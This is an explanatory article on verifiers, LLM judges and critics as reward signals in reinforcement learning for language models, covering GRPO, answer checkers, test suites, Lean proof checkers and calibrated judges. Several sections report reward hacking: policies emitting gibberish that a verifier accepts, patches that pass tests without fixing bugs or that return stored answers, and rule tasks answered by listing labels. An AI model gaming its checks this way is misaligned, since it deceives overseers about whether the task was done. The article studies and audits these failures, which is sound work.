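# Verifiers, LLM judges and critics as reward signals in reinforcement learning for language models

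## How a score on an attempt changes a language model

Reinforcement learning trains a system on scores for its own behaviour, whereas supervised training uses examples of the right behaviour. In outline, a language model receives a task, such as a maths problem or a request for a program, and produces several attempts at it. A scorer grades the attempts, and an optimiser then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more probable and attempts like the low-scoring ones less so. The cycle repeats with new tasks, often for thousands of steps. The model can learn this way without anyone writing out a good solution, as long as it sometimes produces one and the scorer grades it higher than worse attempts.

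Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*, one complete attempt a *rollout*, and the score a *reward*. The scorer may be a program that compares the final answer with an answer key, a second language model that grades the whole attempt, or a network that estimates how well an unfinished attempt will turn out.

These scores are intermediate signals in the sense that they stand in for what the designer wants. For example, the designer may want working software, while the scorer measures whether the software passes forty particular tests. Some scores are also intermediate in time, because they arrive before the attempt is over. An answer key and a model that grades each line of a solution both give stand-in scores, but only the model gives them before the end.

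### From learned preferences to checked answers

OpenAI's InstructGPT made reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) standard in 2022. People compared pairs of answers, a *reward model* learned to predict which one they would prefer, and its prediction served as the reward. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a checking function that gave 10 points for a correct response and 0 otherwise. They ran it on about 30,000 prompts, a mix of maths problems and instructions with checkable constraints, and named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Others had already trained on checked maths answers, but the name and the use of the method within a general training recipe were new. When they added a reward model's scores to the checks, results became noisier and, on grade-school maths, worse.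 *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made the approach famous. An early version of that model, trained only on rule-based rewards for correct answers and correct formatting, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. DeepSeek didn't use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found them open to reward hacking, where the measured reward rises but performance on the task doesn't improve. It still used them for helpfulness and safety, but applied the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. By 2026 the choice had become fairly routine. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that a program could check the responses to every training prompt, so there was no reason to train a separate reward model and accept its noise.

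### From rewards to weights

A raw reward is not much use alone. A reward of 1 on a task that the policy always solves carries no information, and the same reward on a task it nearly always fails carries a lot. Training algorithms therefore work with the *advantage*, which is how much better an attempt scored than some baseline. PPO, the algorithm behind most RLHF (and behind Tülu 3), derives its baseline from a value critic, a second network that predicts the reward and is typically about as large as the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as the dominant choice for training reasoning models. GRPO has no value critic. It samples a group of $G$ attempts at the same task and takes the group's average as the baseline. If the attempts $y_1,\dots,y_G$ earn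 rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, write the core of the weight update like this:

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\eta$ for the step size, and $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ for the probability the policy gives attempt $y_i$ on task $x$. A positive advantage $A_i$ moves the weights along the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$, which makes the attempt more probable, and a negative one moves them the opposite way. The reward enters the update only through $A_i$, so any reasons the scorer had for its verdict are lost.

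Working implementations usually add two limits on how far training moves the model. Clipping stops an update from moving the probability of a token (a word or piece of a word) any further once it has changed by more than a set fraction, commonly 20%, since the attempt was sampled. A token at 0.010, for example, can rise to 0.012 before clipping takes effect. A KL penalty subtracts an amount that grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of a frozen reference copy. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, omits the KL penalty on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from the reference copy anyway.

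### Eight attempts at one problem

Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at a maths problem and gets two right. The verifier, here a program that compares answers, gives those two a reward of 1 and the other six a reward of 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each right attempt then has an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each wrong one $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$.

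(This takes the standard deviation over all eight rewards, as Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, do. Some software divides by seven in place of eight, which gives +1.62 and −0.54. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the estimate depends on this convention, though nothing below turns on it.)

Now let the verifier make a mistake and accept one of the wrong attempts. Three attempts have a reward of 1, the mean rises to 0.375, and all three get +1.29. The opposite mistake, turning down one of the two right attempts, does something different again:

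| What the verifier does | Right attempts | Wrong attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No mistakes | +1.73 each | −0.58 each |
| Accepts one wrong attempt | +1.29 each | +1.29 for the accepted one, −0.77 for the other five |
| Rejects one right attempt | +2.65 for the accepted one, −0.38 for the rejected one | −0.38 each |

In the middle row, the wrong attempt gets as much reinforcement as the right ones, and the right ones lose about a quarter of theirs. In the bottom row, the optimiser discourages a correct attempt as strongly as the wrong ones, though it reinforces the remaining correct attempt more strongly.

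A wrong attempt that earns the reward is a *false positive*, and a right attempt that does not is a *false negative*. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong attempts that the verifier accepts, which is one in six (17%) in the example. It differs from the share of rewards that go to wrong attempts, which is one in three. On the problems a policy finds hardest, a false-positive rate that looks negligible in an audit can still mean that most rewards go to wrong attempts. For example, if the policy solves a problem 2% of the time, and the verifier accepts every right attempt and 5% of the wrong ones, about 70% of the rewards go to wrong attempts. Training may still work, because a right attempt is much more likely to earn a reward than a wrong one. Youden's index measures this difference as the share of right attempts accepted minus the share of wrong attempts accepted.

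One mistaken verdict among thousands of groups will probably have little effect, but mistakes that recur for the same kind of attempt can add up. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) cite an idealised analysis in which GRPO raises the policy's success rate above its starting point. The analysis holds for any right-or-wrong reward, so they conclude that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives.

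Whether a verifier's verdict is an error depends on what the designer meant to reward. Gupta and Joshi give the example of a correct final answer that rests on faulty reasoning. Accepting it is a false positive if the goal is valid reasoning, but not if the goal is only a correct answer.

Counting errors requires another way to tell which attempts were right. An *oracle* is a trusted check of the true goal, such as an expert's reading of each solution or a much larger set of tests than the one used in training. Oracles are generally too slow or expensive to supply the reward itself, so researchers apply them to a sample of attempts. Gupta and Joshi recommend recording an oracle's reward alongside the training reward throughout a run. If the training reward rises and the oracle's does not, the policy is getting better at something other than the task.

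### Groups that produce no update

When all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The computation used to generate the attempts then produces no change in the weights. (Strictly, the formula gives 0/0 in these cases, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator.)

Bay and Yearick work out exactly how the size of the update depends on the split. With $k$ right attempts out of $G$, the formula gives each right attempt an advantage of $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$ and each wrong one $-\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$. Putting these into the update and collecting terms, the group's contribution comes out as

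$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\left(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-\right)$$

where $\bar{s}_+$ is the average gradient of the right attempts and $\bar{s}_-$ that of the wrong ones. The factor in front is just the standard deviation of the rewards. It is 0.5 for an even split of eight, 0.433 for two right out of eight, 0.33 for one, and 0 when they all agree.

If the policy solves a task with probability $p$, all $G$ attempts in a group get the same score with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. With eight attempts, this happens in less than 1% of groups for a problem solved half the time, and in about two-thirds of groups for one solved 5% of the time. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured success rates for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. At a group size of eight, 44% of groups would produce no update. Increasing the group size to 64 lowers that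 to 17%, but 11% of the problems were either never solved or always solved in 64 tries, and no group size helps at those success rates.

That calculation uses a frozen model, and the share in a real run depends on the tasks and the reward. *MR-IQA-2* (2026), which trains a model to rate image quality, reports 3,282 such groups out of 20,832, or just under 16%.

One fix is to discard groups in which every attempt got the same score and keep sampling until the batch is full. *DAPO* does this, and it gave the largest gain of any single change in that recipe, raising the AIME 2024 score from 42 to 50 when added after four other changes. In *MR-IQA-2*, the same method gave somewhat better results but required 1.87 times as many rollouts and about 40% more training time, and the final system went back to plain GRPO. Whatever the sampling budget, the policy learns nothing from a problem if its group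 is discarded because every attempt failed, and problems just out of the policy's reach are presumably the ones its designers would most like it to learn from.

### What a signal looks at and what it returns

Eight failed attempts are rarely equally bad. One may have set the problem up correctly and slipped in the last line, while another was nonsense from the start, but a check of the final answer gives both a zero. Even in a group with both successes and failures, GRPO applies an attempt's advantage to every token in that attempt. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that this penalises the good steps in a solution that goes wrong only at the end. Both problems are reasons to look for denser signals, which distinguish between failures or between the parts of a single attempt.

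*VeriGate* (2026) computes advantages from the verifier's verdicts as usual when a group contains both right and wrong attempts. It computes them from the scores of a process reward model, which scores individual steps, only when all the attempts fail.

The available signals differ in how much of an attempt they look at and in what they give back:

| Signal | Looks at | Returns |
| --- | --- | --- |
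| Answer checker | The final answer | A bit: right or wrong |
| Test suite or proof checker | The whole program or proof | Usually a bit |
| Judge (a language model as grader) | The whole response, or two side by side | A bit, a grade or a preference |
| Judge with a rubric (a list of weighted criteria) | The whole response, one criterion at a time | A number |
| Value critic | An attempt cut off at some point | A number: the expected final reward |
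| Process reward model | A single step, given the steps before it | A number per step |
| Critique model | A response or a step | A text saying what is wrong |

The GRPO formula accepts any number as a reward, so a grade from 0 to 10 works as well as a 0 or 1, and the grades for eight attempts are seldom all identical. Written feedback must either be converted to a number before it can be used in the formula or be given to the policy to read before it tries again.

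Scoring an attempt in more detail can take much more compute. Singh and colleagues tested a reward that cuts each attempt at five places, has the policy finish it four times from each cut, and uses the share of correct endings to estimate how promising the attempt was at that point. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this beat plain GRPO by 1.5 percentage points after the same number of updates, but the extra continuations took up 91% of all the tokens generated. Plain GRPO finished 14.3 points ahead when the token budgets were equal, and 7.8 points ahead when the training times were equal. Choosing better problems did help at equal compute. Training mostly on problems that a lightweight predictor expected the policy to solve about half the time gained 1.7 points on one small model and 0.8 on another. These gains are small (plain GRPO with a doubled initial learning rate came within half a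 point of them), and the models had at most 4 billion parameters and wrote short solutions, so the trade-off may well differ for large models on long tasks.

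## Programs that check answers, code and proofs

Rewards computed by programs take the fewest resources to produce. A program returns the same verdict every time it checks the same attempt, so it repeats any mistake on every attempt of that kind. These programs include answer checkers, test suites and proof checkers, which differ in how often they err and in whether they tend to reject correct attempts or accept wrong ones.

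### Answer checkers

An answer checker extracts the final answer from an attempt, usually by looking for a box or a phrase such as "the answer is". It then normalises the answer by removing spaces, dollar signs and other markup, and tests whether the result is equivalent to the answer key.

Suppose the answer key is "1/2" and the attempt ends with "0.5". Extraction and normalisation leave both unchanged, so the verdict depends on the equivalence test. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) compares four such tests. An exact string match rejects the answer, as does a string match that ignores differences in whitespace and in LaTeX, the markup language for mathematical notation. A test that compares the answers as plain numbers also rejects it, because it can't parse "1/2". The most flexible test also parses fractions, converts percentages and ignores the order of items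 in a set, so it reads "1/2" as 0.5 and accepts the answer.

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured how much these choices matter. Xin took 4,990 reference answers and rewrote them in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or turning a fraction into a decimal. Any rejection of such a rewrite is a false negative by construction, so nobody has to adjudicate. Four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites:

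| Configuration | Rewrites accepted | Main causes of failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| String normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | Whitespace and punctuation (50% of failures), fractions and decimals (32%) |
| Cascade of string, numeric and algebraic tests | 87.3% | Crashes while parsing the answer |
| Math-Verify, default LaTeX mode | 79.9% | Whitespace and punctuation (93%) |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression mode | 53.8% | Whitespace and punctuation (74%), maths-mode markup (23%) |

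The bottom two rows are both Math-Verify, a Hugging Face library, with different settings, and they disagreed on half of the rewrites. Most of the failures are trivial. For example, Math-Verify in both modes accepts the fraction one half written in LaTeX but rejects it when a full stop follows. The cascade returned no verdict on about one in eight rewrites, but it was right about all the others. If the training code turns a crash into a reward of 0, the effect is the same as a rejection.

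(Xin scored each configuration only on the forms it claims to handle, so the percentages cover slightly different sets of rewrites. They also don't give the error rate in training, since models don't produce all these variants equally often.)

The same audit found that the cascade can accept wrong answers because it treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 0.01%. When Xin tested it with answers that were off by one, it rejected all of them for reference values below 10,000 and accepted all of them for values of 10,000 or more. The tolerance makes sense for measurements, but off-by-one answers are a typical mistake in counting problems.

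In *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular checkers on 8,000 model responses to problems from four training datasets. GPT-4o judged whether each response matched the answer key, and two human annotators agreed closely with it on a sample of 200. More than 99% of the answers that the checkers accepted were right, but the checkers accepted only 86% of the right answers on average, and 78% on one of the newer and harder datasets. They also did worse on answers from strong models than on answers from weak ones. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the harder problems, which only strong models solve and whose right answers the rules often reject.

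Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% were right. A checker that misses only 14% of right answers could produce that figure if the policy is usually right. For example, if a policy is right 80% of the time, and the checker accepts 86% of its right answers and none of its wrong ones, then 36% of the rejections are mistakes.

These mistakes also tend to fall on the same problems, because all the attempts in a GRPO group share one answer key. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between the checker's errors within groups of eight, from *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* That paper converts a correlation $\rho$ among $k$ attempts into an effective number of independent ones:

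$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

With $k = 8$ and $\rho = 0.53$ this gives 1.7, though some of the correlation may just reflect how hard each problem is. If the answer key has "1/2" and every correct attempt gives "0.5", the group scores zero and the problem produces no update. If one attempt gives "1/2", it alone earns the reward, and the policy learns to write fractions. Gupta and Joshi mention a policy that similarly learned to append the box that Math-Verify looks for.

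### Letting a model overrule the checker

When a rule-based checker accepts an answer, it is nearly always right, so a language model can be used to recheck only the answers it rejects. Huang and colleagues built such a hybrid. On a fixed set of responses, it accepted about 3 percentage points more of the right answers than the rule-based checker alone, and over 98% of its acceptances were still right. Others have since trained small models, such as TinyV, to recheck the rejections.

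They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, once with the rule-based checker alone and once with a hybrid of that checker and an off-the-shelf 1.5-billion-parameter model. Average accuracy on six maths benchmarks was 55.1% with the checker alone and 58.3% with the hybrid. Part of that gap came from scoring the benchmarks with a rule-based checker. When GPT-4o scored them instead, the figures were 58.4% and 60.4%.

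Huang and colleagues next fine-tuned the small model to be a better verifier. On the responses that the rules had rejected, it now recognised 62% of the right answers, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were right, up from 68%. It should therefore have been a better source of rewards, and training looked normal for about 450 iterations. Then the training reward rose sharply, while an oracle reward, obtained by having GPT-4o grade 1,000 sampled problems at each checkpoint, did not. Benchmark accuracy fell and the run collapsed. The policy had learned to give answers consisting of a single symbol or a long stretch of meaningless text, which the verifier often accepted.

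The headline table gives the best result from each run, so it doesn't show the collapse. It lists the hacked run at 58.1%, almost the same as the healthy one.

It's not clear that any test before training would have predicted this. Huang and colleagues later tried 13 kinds of deceptive answer on a range of verifiers. Fine-tuning had made their model easier to fool with misleading opening phrases (35% of attempts succeeded, up from 22%) but harder to fool with gibberish (11%, down from 21%). Yet gibberish was one of the two tricks the policy used. The off-the-shelf model was vulnerable to both tricks, but the policy trained against it didn't exploit them. Models that give a verdict without reasoning first were much harder to fool. Two of them, from the xVerify family, accepted about 1% or less of the deceptive answers in each of the six categories in the main results.

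### Test suites

The usual way to check code is to run it. Each test runs the program on an input and compares the output with the expected one, and the program normally earns the reward only if it passes every test. This avoids the problem of equivalent forms, since two programs that look very different can pass the same tests. But a program can pass every test and still be wrong on inputs the tests don't cover.

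Early coding benchmarks had very few tests per task. HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python tasks from 2021, became standard for measuring coding ability, and people have also used MBPP for training. Gupta and Joshi report that when the EvalPlus project expanded HumanEval's tests 80-fold in 2023, models' measured success rates fell by up to 19% to 29%, depending on how many attempts per task were counted. They add that 11% of HumanEval's own reference solutions were wrong. MBPP has about three tests per task, while its extended version has about 105. In one 2026 experiment, 15% of the programs that passed the original MBPP tests failed the extended ones.

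Recent environments use tests from real software projects. In SWE-bench Verified, a model receives a code repository and a bug description and must write a patch. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had language models attack 49 of these tasks by writing patches that pass the tests without fixing the bug. Rajan then ran each successful patch alongside the project's real fix, and counted a task as hackable if the two behaved differently on some input. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4 could hack 22.4% of the tasks, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 could hack 57.8%. In R2E-Gym, a set of environments built for training, Sonnet 4 could hack between 2 and 4 of 16 tasks.

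(An earlier version of the audit reported 28.6% for SWE-bench Verified, and other papers, including Gupta and Joshi's survey, still quote nearly that figure. Three of the 14 tasks behind it turned out to accept only the real fix, which the attacker had reproduced.)

The 57.8% figure probably overstates the rate a policy would encounter. The attacker could read the first 30 lines of the real fix, and without them the rate falls to 32%. A patch that behaves differently from the real fix may also be a reasonable alternative. Counting only tasks where the patches differ on an input that the bug report describes lowers the rate to 21.8%, even when the attacker can read the 30 lines. The sample is also small and comes from two of the benchmark's twelve repositories.

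Rajan also tested what happens without a deliberate attack, by checking 873 patches from a public training set that had been kept because they passed their tests. About one in five behaved differently from the real fix on a case described in the bug report. A model reviewed these differences and judged 6.9% of the 873 patches wrong, compared with 5.4% in a similar set from R2E-Gym. Some of the wrong patches were ordinary mistakes, but one detected the test's random numbers and returned stored answers. No person labelled any of these cases, and a second model that reviewed the first set agreed only moderately with the first model. Counting every patch in that set that either model judged wrong gives a rate of 10.5%.

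### Two training runs with weak checks

These audits count errors but don't show how training on those errors affects a policy. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested this on MBPP, fixing the main hypotheses and success criteria before looking at any results. Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model with GRPO on the same 250 tasks for 400 steps, using five random seeds for each. Rewards for one copy came from the original tests, and rewards for the other came from the extra tests in the extended version of MBPP.

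The copy with the original tests received 8.37 percentage points more reward. On held-out tasks scored with the extra tests, it was only 0.20 points behind the other copy. The upper confidence bound on the gap was 0.75 points, half of the 1.5 points Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable loss.

Zhang's explanation is that training selected errors that the model was already making and didn't teach it new ones. The untrained model produced the same kinds of wrong output. False positives made up about 15% of rewarded attempts at the start and about 15% at the end, and a longer run of 800 steps showed no growth either. GRPO also doesn't favour wrong programs over right ones that pass in the same group. (In about 12% of the groups where anything passed, though, only wrong programs did.)

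This is only partly reassuring, because both copies improved by less than 3 points on the held-out MBPP tasks. A loss of 1.5 points would have been more than half of that gain. Two other small models gave similar results, which makes a fluke less likely, but larger models or longer runs might still learn to exploit the weak tests.

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, did see exploitation grow. In their tasks, a model reads descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and must write a logical rule that tells them apart, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The verifier checks that the rule labels every train in the task correctly. A response that lists the eastbound trains by name also passes, although it contains no rule.

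To catch this, Helff and colleagues rename all the trains and cars and run the same response again. A real rule still works after the renaming, but a list fails because the names in it no longer exist. On 1,000 tasks, GPT-5 nano gave a disguised or open list 368 times, including on 184 of the 250 hardest tasks. GPT-5 mini did so 83 times at high reasoning effort and never at low effort, and the full GPT-5 did so four times. None of the models trained without RLVR did it.

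That comparison is suggestive at best, because Helff and colleagues had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and two open models trained with RLVR didn't produce lists either. Their training experiment is better evidence, because they trained the same 7-billion-parameter Olmo model twice and changed only the verifier. With the original verifier, the reward and the score after renaming rose together until about step 250. After that, the reward kept rising while the score levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. In the other run, the score after renaming was the reward, and the gap stayed close to zero.

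The weak check that accepted lists of trains did much more harm than the one on MBPP, most likely because listing the trains works on every task of this type, so a reward for it on one task makes it more probable on all the others. A wrong MBPP program that earns a reward on one task is of little use on others. On the MBPP task with the largest persistent leak, all 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were different from each other. The two experiments also differ in model size and subject, so comparing them can't confirm this explanation.

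### Proof checkers

Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. Its core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. An accepted proof establishes the formal statement, but the kernel has no access to the original problem in English, so it can't check that the two match. Lean can also report where a proof fails, so it can score single steps as well as whole attempts.

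A translation can go wrong in ways that are easy to miss. It may leave out a condition or half of the question, or include contradictory assumptions, from which anything can be proved. A formula copied symbol for symbol from a textbook can also change meaning, because Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers and division by zero as 0.

In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) searched five Lean benchmarks for faults. Their automatic checks produced 4,833 findings in about 10,000 problems, and a machine could confirm the fault in 398 of these findings. Neither total is an error rate, because the problems include several overlapping versions of the same benchmarks, most of the findings are warnings about things like an unguarded division, and half of the confirmed faults come from one benchmark's use of axioms, which Lean accepts without proof.

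The faults can raise or lower scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave two theorem-proving models 20 problems with confirmed faults that made them impossible to prove, and the models solved none. After the statements were corrected, one model solved three and the other solved two. Other statements were weaker than the original problem, and repairing them lowered the models' scores. In training, an impossible statement only wastes compute, but a weakened one rewards the policy for proving something easier, which is worse. Outside benchmarks, Harmonic's prover Aristotle solved a weakened version of one of Paul Erdős's problems, and the mistranslation was noticed only because the proof was trivial.

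The software around the kernel can also fail. In versions of Lean before 4.20, a bug let one proof-search command report success without a kernel-checked proof. At least three published proofs by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. Rajan found a task in another benchmark where a submission could switch off the kernel's check. Developers can patch flaws like these, and the Lean community has released a stricter evaluation tool, but mistranslated statements are much harder to find. *ProofPatch* (2026), a tool for reviewing Lean statements, uses automatic probes to look for them. When the probes flagged a definite fault, they were right 45 times out of 47, but they caught only 5% to 8% of the statements that didn't match the original problem. Most of the statements they missed were true and consistent but expressed a different problem. Language models can compare the English with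 the Lean, but they raise too many false alarms. On a test set of 92 problems, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were right.

### What makes a program reject or accept too much

Every verifier has some *verifier gap*, a difference between what it accepts and what its designer meant it to accept. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of the errors depends on what the program checks and on who built it. Much of this pattern depends on whether passing the check is a necessary or a sufficient condition for being right. Matching the answer key is nearly sufficient, but a right answer can take a form that the rules don't cover, so answer checkers mostly err by rejecting right answers. Passing a good set of tests is necessary, but a wrong program can also pass, so test suites mostly err by accepting wrong programs. The train verifier is an extreme case because it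 accepts a list of the trains' labels as well as any correct rule.

The exceptions fit this too. An answer checker can accept wrong answers when a numerical tolerance loosens its comparison. A test written around one particular fix may require details missing from the bug report, and then passing it is no longer necessary for a patch to be correct. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks, which found that the tests for at least 59.4% of them rejected correct solutions. The same benchmark can evidently be too lenient on some patches and too strict on others.

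Weak tests are hard to repair because the new tests can also be wrong. Rajan had a language model write new tests to block the wrong patches, but 61.9% of those that gave a clear result failed on the real fix. A policy rewarded by such tests would get no reward for a correct fix. When the repair process didn't screen out these tests, a judge model classified seven of eight hackable tasks as fixed, but running the tests confirmed only one. Zhang found a similar problem with the extra MBPP tests. In an audit of all 2,821 rewarded attempts that failed them, only about half were definitely wrong. The other cases included faulty extra tests, invalid inputs and programs that ran out of time.

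With enough care, both kinds of error can be rare. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) describes a verifier for scientific software that wrongly accepted three and wrongly rejected six of 1,200 audit cases. All six wrong rejections involved a surface with the same geometry as the reference but a different mesh, much like rejecting "0.5" when the reference answer is "1/2". However, the audit used cases with labels fixed in advance, and a policy in training may produce outputs unlike any of them.

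Rajan's work on another set of scientific tasks shows that the result of an audit depends heavily on its method. An AI agent with an hour per task tried to fool the graders and failed on all 61 tasks it finished. Rajan then corrupted the reference outputs for 40 tasks in simple ways, such as rescaling or shuffling the numbers, and five graders accepted outputs that were clearly wrong. One checked only the number of rows in each table and the table's smallest value.

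## Language models as judges

Rule-based checkers can't tell whether an essay is persuasive or whether medical advice leaves out something important, so developers use another language model as a judge for tasks like these. The judge reads the task, the attempt, grading instructions and sometimes a reference answer. Developers can change what it rewards by editing the instructions, which is much easier than writing a new checker. But a judge produces text, or probabilities over possible texts, which the training code has to convert to a number before computing an advantage.

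### From a verdict to a number

The simplest kind of judge checks answers and gives a reward of 1 or 0, but doesn't need a rule for every form a right answer can take. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a 196-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company StepFun, describes using such judges for science and maths questions. In a test over 450 training steps, they gave results 2.0% better on average than Math-Verify.

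A judge can also give a grade. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, had judges grade responses from 0 to 9. Whole-number grades leave many attempts tied, so they used the expected grade as the reward:

$$s = \sum_{x=0}^{9} x\,p(x)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability that the judge assigns to grade $x$. If it assigns 0.2 to a 6, 0.5 to a 7 and 0.3 to an 8, the reward is 7.1. Another attempt whose most probable grade is also 7 might get a reward of 6.8, which breaks the tie.

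Many judges compare two attempts instead of grading one. In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues had the judge compare each attempt in a GRPO group with all the others, and the reward was the share of comparisons it won:

$$r(y_i) = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \mathbb{1}\big[J(y_i, y_j) = y_i\big]$$

$J(y_i, y_j)$ is the attempt that the judge prefers, and the bracket is 1 if that is $y_i$ and 0 otherwise. If the judge compares each pair once, the rewards in a group average one half however good or bad the attempts are, so they show which attempts are better than the others but not whether any is good. The method also requires many comparisons, 28 for eight attempts and 120 for sixteen, and training took roughly six times as long as it did with grades.

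### The reward model in Step 3.5 Flash

StepFun keeps the number of comparisons down by comparing each attempt with one fixed reference response. Its judge is a reasoning model, meaning that it writes out its thinking before it answers, and it outputs a confidence score for the attempt winning. The training code turns this score into a win rate with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons. The model gives each response a strength, and a response of strength $s$ beats one of strength $s_0$ with probability

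$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s - s_0)}}$$

Equal strengths give a win rate of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. StepFun applies a length penalty to the confidence score before the conversion, so a longer attempt has to be better than a shorter one to earn the same reward. For example, if the penalty cut a lead from 2 to 1, the win rate would fall from 88% to 73%. Attempts with invented citations, overconfident claims or inconsistent language get a reward of zero.

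StepFun trained the judge itself by reinforcement learning, on pairs of responses with a known preference. However, a judge can pick the better response for a bad reason, and rewarding the pick reinforces that reason. StepFun therefore added a second verifier, MetaRM, which lowers the judge's reward when it finds that a correct preference rests on flawed logic. In a test over 200 training steps, the judge with MetaRM gave results 0.5% to 3% better than the judge without it on every benchmark.

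Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, studied judges that compare two responses on several criteria and then choose between them. Training on the final choice alone raised its accuracy from 72.8% to 74.9%, but lowered the accuracy of the verdicts on individual criteria from 58.6% to 54.3%. They then added one signal that guided the judge towards good criteria and another that rewarded verdicts that agreed with a separate model, which saw only one criterion at a time. With both signals, accuracy was 76.7% on the final choice and 65.8% on the criteria.

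### Calibration

A developer can also use the probability that the judge assigns to a verdict as the reward, instead of the written verdict. If the question is "Is the final answer correct?" and the judge gives "correct" a probability of 0.8, the reward is 0.8. Such scores are *calibrated* if about 80% of the responses that score 0.8 are correct, and likewise for other scores.

Whether this matters in training depends on the formula for the advantage. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which removes the judge's uncertainty: a group with four rewards of 0.55 and four of 0.45 gets the same advantages as one with four 1s and four 0s. Dr. GRPO, a variant, leaves out the division, so the first group's advantages are one-tenth as large as the second's. If the scores are calibrated, this gives more weight to problems where the judge can distinguish correct answers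 from incorrect ones. If the judge is overconfident on one kind of task, that kind of task has more influence on the policy than it should.

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, trained a policy on calibrated scores, using Dr. GRPO's version of the advantage. Their judge is a 26-billion-parameter model with a special output layer that returns a probability for each option in a list, without generating any text. They ask each question with the options in both orders and average the results. They then correct the probability $p$ with two constants:

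$$r = \sigma\big(a \cdot \operatorname{logit}(p) + b\big)$$

The logit, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, spreads probabilities over the whole number line, and $\sigma$ turns the result back into a probability. The constant $a$ stretches or compresses the scores and $b$ shifts them. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted both on 1,024 labelled maths answers from other models and kept them fixed during training. (In their offline tests, about 100 labels were enough.)

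They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 steps with each of several rewards, and measured its accuracy on 500 held-out maths problems:

| Reward | Accuracy after training |
| --- | --- |
| None (untrained model) | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge built on the same base model, read from the probability of its verdict | 75.5% |
| Calibrated decision model | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

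The calibrated reward did as well as the answer key without access to any reference answers, and the random reward shows that training alone didn't cause the gain. It's less clear that the gain came from better calibration. Even after the same two-constant correction, the ordinary judge's average calibration error on the policy's own answers was nearly twice as large (0.141 against 0.074). Yet the policy trained with that judge finished only 1.3 points behind, which is within the noise for one run of each. Agnihotri and Kapoor point out that 57% of the groups had all eight attempts right or all eight wrong, and a better ranking can't help much in those groups.

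Calibration on one kind of task also doesn't guarantee calibration on another. In a separate run on problems that the untrained model mostly failed, the judge gave the policy's answers an average probability of 0.28, but only 17% were right. The policy scored 74.1% on the held-out problems, compared with 75.3% for training on the answer key, though this gap could also be noise. On code, even answers with a raw score above 0.9 were right only 74% of the time. A judge that reads a program without running it can miss an edge case that a hidden test covers.

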